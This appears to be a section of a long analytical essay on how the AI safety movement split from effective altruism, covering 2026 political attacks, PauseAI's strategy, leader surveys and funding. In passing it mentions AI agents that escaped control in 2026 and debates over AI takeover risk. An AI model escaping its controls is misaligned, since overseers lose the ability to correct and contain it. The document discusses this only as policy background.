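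The attacks became official policy a year later. The sequence began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a political commentator describes how right-wing users of X suspected a campaign, followed the grants behind the groups that spread the warning, and kept arriving at effective altruism. Within days administration officials were using the term:

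- Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.
- Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports.
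- A White House memo called the ideology "globalist" and cultish, in the account that Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, takes from Axios.

Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, also linked the two, arguing that effective altruism was the force behind AI safety and that its followers wanted to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a critique from the left, also describes the struggle over AI safety policy as one between effective altruists and the Trump administration's allies. Even Scribner's neutral explainer calls Coefficient Giving "EA-linked" and gives its old name.

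So opponents have not accepted the new identity. Their hostility comes from disagreements over policy rather than from the label. The Defense Department quarrelled with Anthropic over what the military could do with its models, and Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" because he thought caution would help China. The label became useful to opponents once they disagreed. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an article from *The Economist* in Hindustan Times, observes that critics of AI warnings find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". Effective altruists are an easy target. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, they were 70 per cent left-leaning, 75 per cent white and nearly 69 per cent male.

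There is little sign that the attacks have calmed the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll, taken after they began, in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll does not measure how the label affects Republican senators who fear a primary challenge, and Forlini reports worries that the attacks could break up an emerging bipartisan agreement.

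The people who kept the name "effective altruism" have found the attention useful. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that people were now "curious to learn about us" (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He also has his own reasons to want effective altruism and AI safety kept apart. He said it would be false to equate the two, because global health and development had received much more of the movement's money for years.

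### More capable models and the incidents of 2026

A simpler explanation for most of the record is that AI became more capable and more alarming, which also fits the timing better than relabeling does. AI safety's distance from effective altruism grew gradually after 2022, but support came in bursts, first in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and again in the summer of 2026. The veto in California, the end of Biden's order and Vance's speech all came between those bursts. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported SB 1047 in 2024, and more than ten times as many signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later.

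Allies also cited events as their reasons, but almost none cited names. Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in. Axios attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* follows the same order, from the escaped agents to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. Yáñez-Richards reports that France then sponsored a UN Security Council session at which Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both supported international safeguards.

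The explanation has gaps. The superintelligence statement and the laws in California and New York came before the incidents of 2026, while Washington was moving the other way. Events also produced enemies, since the warnings of September 2026 prompted the administration's campaign. And somebody had to have a letter ready to sign and bills ready to introduce; Obernolte, for example, was amending an existing bill. "Pacing the Frontier" had organizational help from Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two groups that the Stanford Review links to effective altruism. If the Review is right, the parent movement's money helped AI safety use its opportunity, which is a reason for a cause not to cut its old ties completely.

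Many voters who turned against AI companies in 2026 were not thinking about escaped agents. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres influenced key races as Democrats won control of Congress. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit, and in an exit poll two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. The AI safety movement did not cause this anger, and limits on where companies may build would not make models safer.

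### A broader base, or a narrower one

The anger is still an opportunity, and advocates disagree about whether to take it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published before the elections, argues that they should. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, and some of their signs made sense only to insiders. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. The same research found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women work in the field. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate one way or another, and that groups with organized voters will decide what the law contains. On this view, AI safety should start from jobs, surveillance and children, and present extinction as a further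 consequence of letting a few companies do as they please.

The insiders' victories have been fragile, which supports McCoy's argument. So does the failure of the American climate bill in 2010, when its backers had no local network to turn to after bargaining in Washington broke down. A wider coalition would also do more than any new name could to make the effective altruism label less accurate, and perhaps less damaging. According to Transformer, the public now finds it very hard to tell AI safety and effective altruism apart.

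Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks it would try to satisfy everyone and so drop extinction risk, the one concern that nobody else will take up. Proposals that draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres, can be bad policy. He believes AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and most people's existing mild support for regulation, and a clumsy campaign could lose both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expects an alliance with wider anti-AI groups to attract many passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cites arguments about data centres' water use as an example.

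A mass movement also has less control over who speaks for it. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old after a petrol bomb attack on Altman's house. The suspect had posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him calling burning down the laboratories a proper reaction to the AI race. That decision was probably sensible, since Austrian moderates in the experiment described earlier gained support only when they distanced themselves from radicals. But the Center lost a former television producer who had come to the subject from outside the field and wanted to explain it to ordinary families.

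Leicht's fear of drift is reasonable, because voters who want cheaper electricity and fewer data centres may be satisfied long before AI is safe. His alternative also has a weakness, because mild public support did not protect Biden's order and the experts' credibility did not stop the White House from calling them a cult.

PauseAI's American branch tries to keep its message bipartisan because it saw climate change become a party issue. The 2026 midterms made this harder, because the candidates who campaigned hardest against technology companies were mostly Democrats. Republicans such as Maloy still support some safeguards, and Florida's new Republican governor-elect, Byron Donalds, came out for state regulation after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting him. A federal law needs more Republican supporters because, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed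 out after the election, it takes 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto it.

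## AI safety's internal cohesion since 2022

People in AI safety are divided over several issues, including whether to build a popular movement. Framing theory predicts a split when those who adopt a new label disown those who keep the old one. Ferree's account of resonance predicts that a movement will slowly drop demands that are hard to express in its new language. Both predictions are hard to test in AI safety without a study that follows the same members and organizations from 2022 onwards. The evidence is members' testimony, a few surveys and the public record of what groups have asked for.

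### How influence could replace the original aim

In the 2025 essay *The soul of EA is in trouble*, the effective altruist Matt Reardon argues that many prominent people in his movement now think its ideas have served their purpose. They believe those ideas identified AI as the most important problem, and the remaining work is to build organizations, hire talented people and make political alliances. Reardon thinks this will change who joins and the goals of existing organizations.

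A group with a neutral name attracts people who do not share the original reasons for its work. Reardon describes a retreat of about 25 people, run by a local EA group that had changed its name but kept the same causes. Only three or four were vegetarian, whereas before 2023 he would have expected about 70 per cent. A talk on earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate more) drew the questions one would expect from strangers and mildly offended a few listeners. Reardon says the story is fictionalized, so it illustrates his worry but is not evidence for it.

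His example from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, is easier to check. The course's summary reading on the risks of AI covered discrimination, copyright, privacy and faulty driverless cars before the dangers he cares about. He has met people who finished the course and seemed not to know that anyone worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Such recruits might spend their careers working on biased software or petty fraud and call it AI safety.

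Organizations can lose their aim too. Reardon says that groups founded by effective altruists have turned to more ordinary questions to gain credibility. He admits that this has worked and that they now have better staff, more contacts and more influence, which they plan to use once there are clearer ways to reduce existential risk. He compares them to a young idealist in politics who keeps compromising and ends up voting for whatever helps the party at the next election. Student organizers then copy the people they admire, who meet officials and no longer debate moral philosophy or their own donations.

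Reardon's main institutional example is 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that used to help people compare causes and now concentrates on AI. One defence of the change is that it is more honest, because EA groups had long counted moves into AI work as their main success. Reardon replies that this defence assumes what it needs to prove. If the aim was to do the most good, he argues, comparing causes mattered because it might have sent some people to other work or exposed a mistake in the case for AI.

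He concedes that labels carry baggage that makes broad alliances harder, and that people in AI safety need not advertise where their ideas came from. Most of the compromises so far seem sensible to him, and he does not think the movement has reached a crisis. But he objects to people who go further and disparage EA, since outsiders will trace AI safety back to it anyway. The Trump administration's attacks in September 2026 later proved him right on that point.

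A reader replied with three routes by which a search for influence can turn into drift:

- **Waiting too long.** A group keeps its original aim but always sees more influence to gain, and the decisive moment passes before it has used any.
- **Changing values.** Each compromise makes the next one easier. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this with a story in which Gandhi takes a pill that makes him slightly less opposed to murder, and so has slightly less reason to refuse another. In an organization, staff hired for their expertise shift the culture a little, some of the people most worried about extinction leave, and the shift speeds up.
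- **Following status.** Among effective altruists, people win respect by trying to prevent extinction. Elsewhere they win it by building better products or taking up fashionable issues, and the same wish for respect leads them to different work.

The reader guessed that status was the most common route, but did not conclude that AI safety should stay small. Reardon thought all three were happening and reinforcing one another. A study of the same organizations over several years could distinguish them. A group that waits too long would likely keep stating its aim as clearly as ever but do little about it. If a group's values were changing, the staff most worried about extinction would likely leave.

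Another reader blamed the loss of debate on the belief that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years. People who think they have no time defer to experts' quick judgements and stop checking their assumptions. If so, the loss would have happened whatever the movement was called.

Reardon's evidence mostly concerns drift away from effective altruism rather than from AI safety's own aim of preventing severe harm. Someone can eat meat, give nothing to charity and still work hard to prevent a catastrophe. One commenter also objected that veganism is a poor test even of effective altruism, because it is not a cost-effective way to help. The BlueDot graduates are more worrying for AI safety, but a few conversations cannot show how common such graduates are.

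### Does the field need a shared philosophy?

Effective altruism's leaders wanted many of the changes Reardon regrets. In August 2023, 41 of the 45 people invited to a gathering of leading figures in the movement answered a survey, rating statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism | 5.7 |
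| Most EA outreach should include AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas | 5.4 |
| Top universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 |
| Some EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

The respondents were 41 well-connected people, not a sample of the whole movement. But their answers suggest that the parent movement helped plan the separation, unlike in Stallman's quarrel with Raymond. The leaders disagreed most about what should remain of EA inside the new field. The survey's example was "scope sensitivity", which means caring more about a problem when it affects more people.

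Some people wanted AI safety to stay within effective altruism. *General support for "General EA"*, a 2023 post by an organizer in New York, defended both the name and a single movement for all its causes. The organizer considered AI the most important cause but valued the link with global health, partly because proven work on disease lends legitimacy to more speculative work on extinction. AI safety loses that legitimacy when it leaves. The organizer suspected that a silent majority agreed and, because there was no count, asked readers who agreed to say so.

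The case for a field without a common philosophy is that mature professions manage without one. Cancer researchers, for example, do not have to agree on why life is valuable. A new field may need people with unusual convictions because it offers few jobs and little prestige, but once it has salaries and conferences it can recruit people for their skills. Outsiders can also correct a small group's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its faults.

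Doctors can see whether patients recover, though, whereas nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction fell last year. A field that cannot measure its results depends more on its members' reasons for joining, which is the best argument for Reardon's side.

William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, proposed a different division of work in October 2025. He wanted the movement to take up neglected questions about the transition to a world with advanced AI, rather than retreat to its older causes or dissolve into AI safety. These questions include what character AI systems should have, whether they could have interests of their own, and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. Under this plan, effective altruism would keep looking for problems that the established field had missed, and AI safety would not have to adopt effective altruism's philosophy.

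Critics doubt that such a movement would be stable. They argue that if it tells newcomers AI is the answer, it will lose people who care more about the method than about the conclusion. They point to Forethought, MacAskill's research organization, which once funded doctoral students from many disciplines to study how to do the most good and now studies the arrival of superintelligence. MacAskill's proposal would leave more questions open than a pure AI safety movement would, but all of them would concern AI.

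Reardon has since begun a project to revive in-person EA communities. If enough people join, the older identity will survive beside the new field.

### What members say they want

Effective altruists still rate AI risk among their top causes. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, based on about 1,850 responses, Pedersen and Moss report that AI risk tied with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. About 70 per cent of respondents called each of them a top or near-top priority. Highly engaged effective altruists are closer to AI safety's priorities than less engaged ones. They would give 38.9 per cent of the movement's resources to long-term causes and catastrophic risks, compared with 29.7 per cent among the less engaged.

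People's reasons for supporting AI work may be changing slightly. Support for the work rose between 2022 and 2024, while agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Some people now think AI could cause a disaster within ten years, which would justify the work without any special concern for future generations. But the fall was tiny, and people who accept longtermism still rate AI work more highly than those who don't.

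The survey has no meaningful response rate, because nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. It also cannot reliably count people who have given up the label, since they have less reason to answer. The previous edition, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, had about 3,000 responses. The later fall in responses might mean that people had left, or only that fewer people wanted to fill in the survey. Surveys of organizations have had more trouble getting responses. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* received answers from 25 people at a leaders' meeting, but a shorter version sent to other EA organizations received seven replies.

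The most recent evidence is *Survey of AI safety leaders*, carried out in February 2026, which covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, but answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. People who disagree that much about the danger will probably also disagree about what is worth sacrificing to avoid it.

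The leaders agreed more about where additional money and effort should go. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to take over a country or the world. On average, the leaders leaned slightly towards less work on the field's original worry, a takeover by AI systems that do not share human goals. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 mostly wanted more work on that, while those who expected it later wanted less.

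This could be an early sign of goal drift, but there are other explanations. One respondent based their answers on which problems others were neglecting, which is a normal way for effective altruists to set priorities. The question was also ambiguous, so some people may have voted for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget. Another respondent's comment fits Ferree's prediction better. This person favoured work on human takeovers partly because the threat was "potentially more legible to politicians and the public", which suggests that how easily a problem can be explained has begun to affect the field's aims.

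When the leaders chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy came near the top. Technical safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15 per cent. One respondent wanted to prepare so that a serious but survivable accident would lead to a strong response. This plan is reasonable, but a group that follows it could easily wait too long.

A critic who commented on the survey complained that the organizers had invited people who already shared a set of views and had given them essays to read that argued for some of the answers. He thought the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The organizers accepted that the event selected people concerned about existential risk, but believed many had answered before they read the essays. Another commenter named five groups that the invitations might have neglected:

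- the circle around Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI
- the pause campaigners
- academic researchers in machine learning
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- people close to Anthropic.

An attendee replied that about half of the five groups had been decently represented, so an average over those 59 people is weak evidence of how far apart the groups are.

### Insiders and pause campaigners

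The sharpest division is between people who work in or with AI companies and governments, and people who campaign for a pause. The first group tests models, drafts policy and advises officials, and many of its recruits go on to work for developers. One leader in the 2026 survey complained that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs".

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat group and had national groups in more than 15 countries by mid-2026. It wants a binding international treaty that stops the training of the most capable AI systems until people know how to control them. Its leaders think expert briefings fail because politicians have no reason to act on them. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

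The two sides are closer on policy than their quarrels suggest. Many insiders would support governments slowing AI development, or preparing to slow it at a critical point. They object to asking the more responsible companies to stop alone, because less careful rivals would carry on. PauseAI says it demands a treaty and never a unilateral pause.

Part of the hostility to PauseAI is about how it protests. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, an online discussion, one effective altruist called the group's protests "juvenile and unserious" after watching a video in which demonstrators chanted that Anthropic "sucks" and that its chief executive was reckless. The critic thought this would make it harder to work with the companies. The campaigners are also divided between PauseAI and PauseAI US, separate organizations with different leaders and approaches. When PauseAI appealed for money in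 2026, a critic said nobody could judge it without an account of what PauseAI US had done.

People on both sides of this division have dropped the name "effective altruism", which suggests that the change of label did not cause the division. Many insiders dropped it because it put off officials and companies. One campaigner, who had worked at the research group Rethink Priorities, says she had to leave effective altruism to work on a pause. She had concluded that a small core decided what the movement stood for, and that she shared responsibility for their choices as long as she used the name. The New York organizer who defended the name also ranked AI first among the causes.

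The disagreement about strategy is also older than the change of name. Yudkowsky never much trusted the companies trying to build superintelligence. Open Philanthropy took the opposite approach in 2017, when it funded OpenAI and Karnofsky joined the board. After ChatGPT the choice became more urgent, because the companies had far more money and a government might consider a pause.

The label may still have made the division worse. Someone who drops "effective altruist" to seem more respectable has the same reason to avoid protesters, so both decisions can come from wanting to keep powerful allies. Relabeling would then be a result of the insiders' strategy rather than the cause of the split.

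Programmers in the free software and open source camps could disagree about principles and still fix bugs in the same program. AI safety has a partial equivalent in published research, which anyone can use. Political demands are harder to share, because legislators who pass a modest transparency law may feel they have dealt with the subject, and campaigners can then see an insider's success as a setback.

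PauseAI also does not want the role Earth First! chose, which was to make other groups look moderate. It describes its protests as a way to show how many voters care, and leaves defiance to more radical activists. An organization that considers itself mainstream has less reason to accept that moderates must keep their distance from it.

### Would a popular movement hold together?

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement for AI safety would be especially likely to splinter, because the right policy keeps changing as the technology does. People join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge its success by that demand. When leaders change the demand, some members feel betrayed. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would now be defending a rule that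 no longer makes sense.

Other movements can change their policies because they can point to a measurable result. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. AI safety has no such measure, so its leaders would struggle to show that a new demand served the original purpose. Leicht expects members to turn instead to causes with more popular appeal, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, until one of them dominates the movement.

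He also thinks politicians would give less weight to organized support than to unorganized support. In his view, senators rejected the block on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. They might have ignored the phone calls if they could have traced them to a campaign with wealthy funders. He would rather see many small groups with narrow concerns, such as artists worried about copyright, and names the youth organization Encode as a model.

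PauseAI gives nearly the opposite advice. It agrees that a movement cannot rally behind a changing list of policies, and concludes that the movement should make one clear demand. Its leaders call the pause a means to an end and say they would support a better one if it appeared. They add that voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety law, including laws that insiders write.

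PauseAI uses organizational rules to guard against drift. Each national group signs a charter and uses the name under a licence that the central body can withdraw. Members accept a code of conduct, and local groups pass press inquiries upwards. These rules can stop a branch from adopting a new cause in PauseAI's name, but members can still leave, and the rules do not solve Leicht's problem of what happens when the central demand has to change.

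PauseAI's record supports each side a little. In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London in a protest that PauseAI organized with groups concerned about AI's present harms. By PauseAI's own account, people who had come because of those harms decided for themselves at a closing assembly to support a pause, which is the reverse of the capture Leicht fears. A later campaign used the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job" to try to move people from worrying about unemployment to worrying about extinction. Asking them six months later would be an easy way to test whether they had come to worry about extinction or still worried only about unemployment.

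Some campaigners object to Leicht's argument on principle, saying that a small group of experts has no right to decide who discusses a danger to everyone's family. Leicht replied that he welcomes public debate and opposes only deliberately manufacturing a movement. Another reader doubted that changing demands must weaken a movement. This reader wrote that the coalition behind Brexit had reassembled in less than a decade over similar concerns, such as migration, and blamed elites for thwarting Brexit. The reader suggested that a popular pause movement might likewise keep expanding its goals, but admitted that this seldom produces good policy.

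Others want a popular wing beside the experts. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* proposes that some people in the field go to town halls, unions and churches, and build a coalition around the concentration of power. The leaders surveyed in 2026 wanted more work on a related danger, so insiders and a broader public might sincerely share this cause. One fear in the debate around *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a 2026 reply to a later article by Leicht, is that a pause won by populists would omit measures such as export controls. A reader pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential and other risks from AI.

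### Demands in 2023 and afterwards

If relabeling had made the whole field more cautious, its demands should have weakened across the board. They have moved in different directions.

| Who | Earlier demand | Later demand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 (March 2023) | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it (October 2025) | Stronger |
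| PauseAI | An international pause (2023) | A binding treaty with verification and a permanent body to enforce it (2026) | Same aim, more detail |
| Company leaders and staff | Treat extinction as a global priority (May 2023) | Build the means to slow automated AI research (July 2026) | More specific |
| Supporters of California's bills | Safety plans, a shutdown capability and liability for catastrophes (2024) | Published plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers (2025) | Weaker |

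Advocates weakened their demands where they needed a governor's signature. Leicht calls transparency rules and whistleblower protections "low-hanging fruit", and thinks advocates chose them because they did not yet know which stronger policies would work. If so, they were waiting to make stronger demands and had not drifted from their goals. A simpler explanation is that, after the 2024 veto, they asked for less because a weaker bill was more likely to become law.

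The groups that never needed anyone else's agreement kept their demands or raised them. This pattern fits the American climate bill, where environmental groups made concessions because they needed an agreement more than their partners did. It fits relabeling less well, because the Future of Life Institute and the advocates of the California bills all spoke of safety and avoided the label "effective altruism".

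Public demands are an incomplete measure of what people want. An organization can sign a letter making bold demands but spend its budget on something else, or ask for little in public while hoping for much more. Budgets and staff time would be better evidence of drift, but they are harder to compare across groups.

### A few large funders

AI safety and effective altruism have long depended on the same donors. Respondents to the 2023 survey of EA leaders rated how far their organizations deferred to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally), the average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other important source of funding was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

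Shared funders can hold a field together after its members stop sharing a name. Two organizations that apply to the same foundation have a reason not to attack each other in public, and the foundation can introduce their staff and pay for their meetings. But their apparent agreement may then reflect dependence on the funder. The campaigner who left Rethink Priorities says that worry about pleasing Open Philanthropy affected how clearly she could think, and that the funder decided what research the group did and whether it could publish the results. She has since become a critic of the movement, so her account needs corroboration, but the survey suggests that deference was common.

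A dominant funder can also make many groups change direction at once. If it decides that human misuse of AI matters more than AI that escapes control, its grantees may all follow within a year or two. The field would look united, although most of its members might not have changed their minds. McCarthy and Zald's argument implies that as governments and new donors supply more of the money, the risk of such sudden shifts will shrink, but the field may become less united.

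The pause campaigners have received little of this money. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and in mid-2026 it expected to run out of money in October. The Center for AI Safety, which works with companies and legislators, had received many times as much from Open Philanthropy alone, by the estimate quoted earlier. The theory of channelling predicts this gap, although donors may also have judged that the Center would achieve more. Leicht wants donors to go further and publicly dissociate themselves from movement building, so that a badly run protest does not discredit the policy groups they fund.

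Differences in funding have also led the two sides to disagree about what the field lacks. Participants at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people, not money. PauseAI said that about 200 people applied to volunteer every month, but it could not afford to train them.
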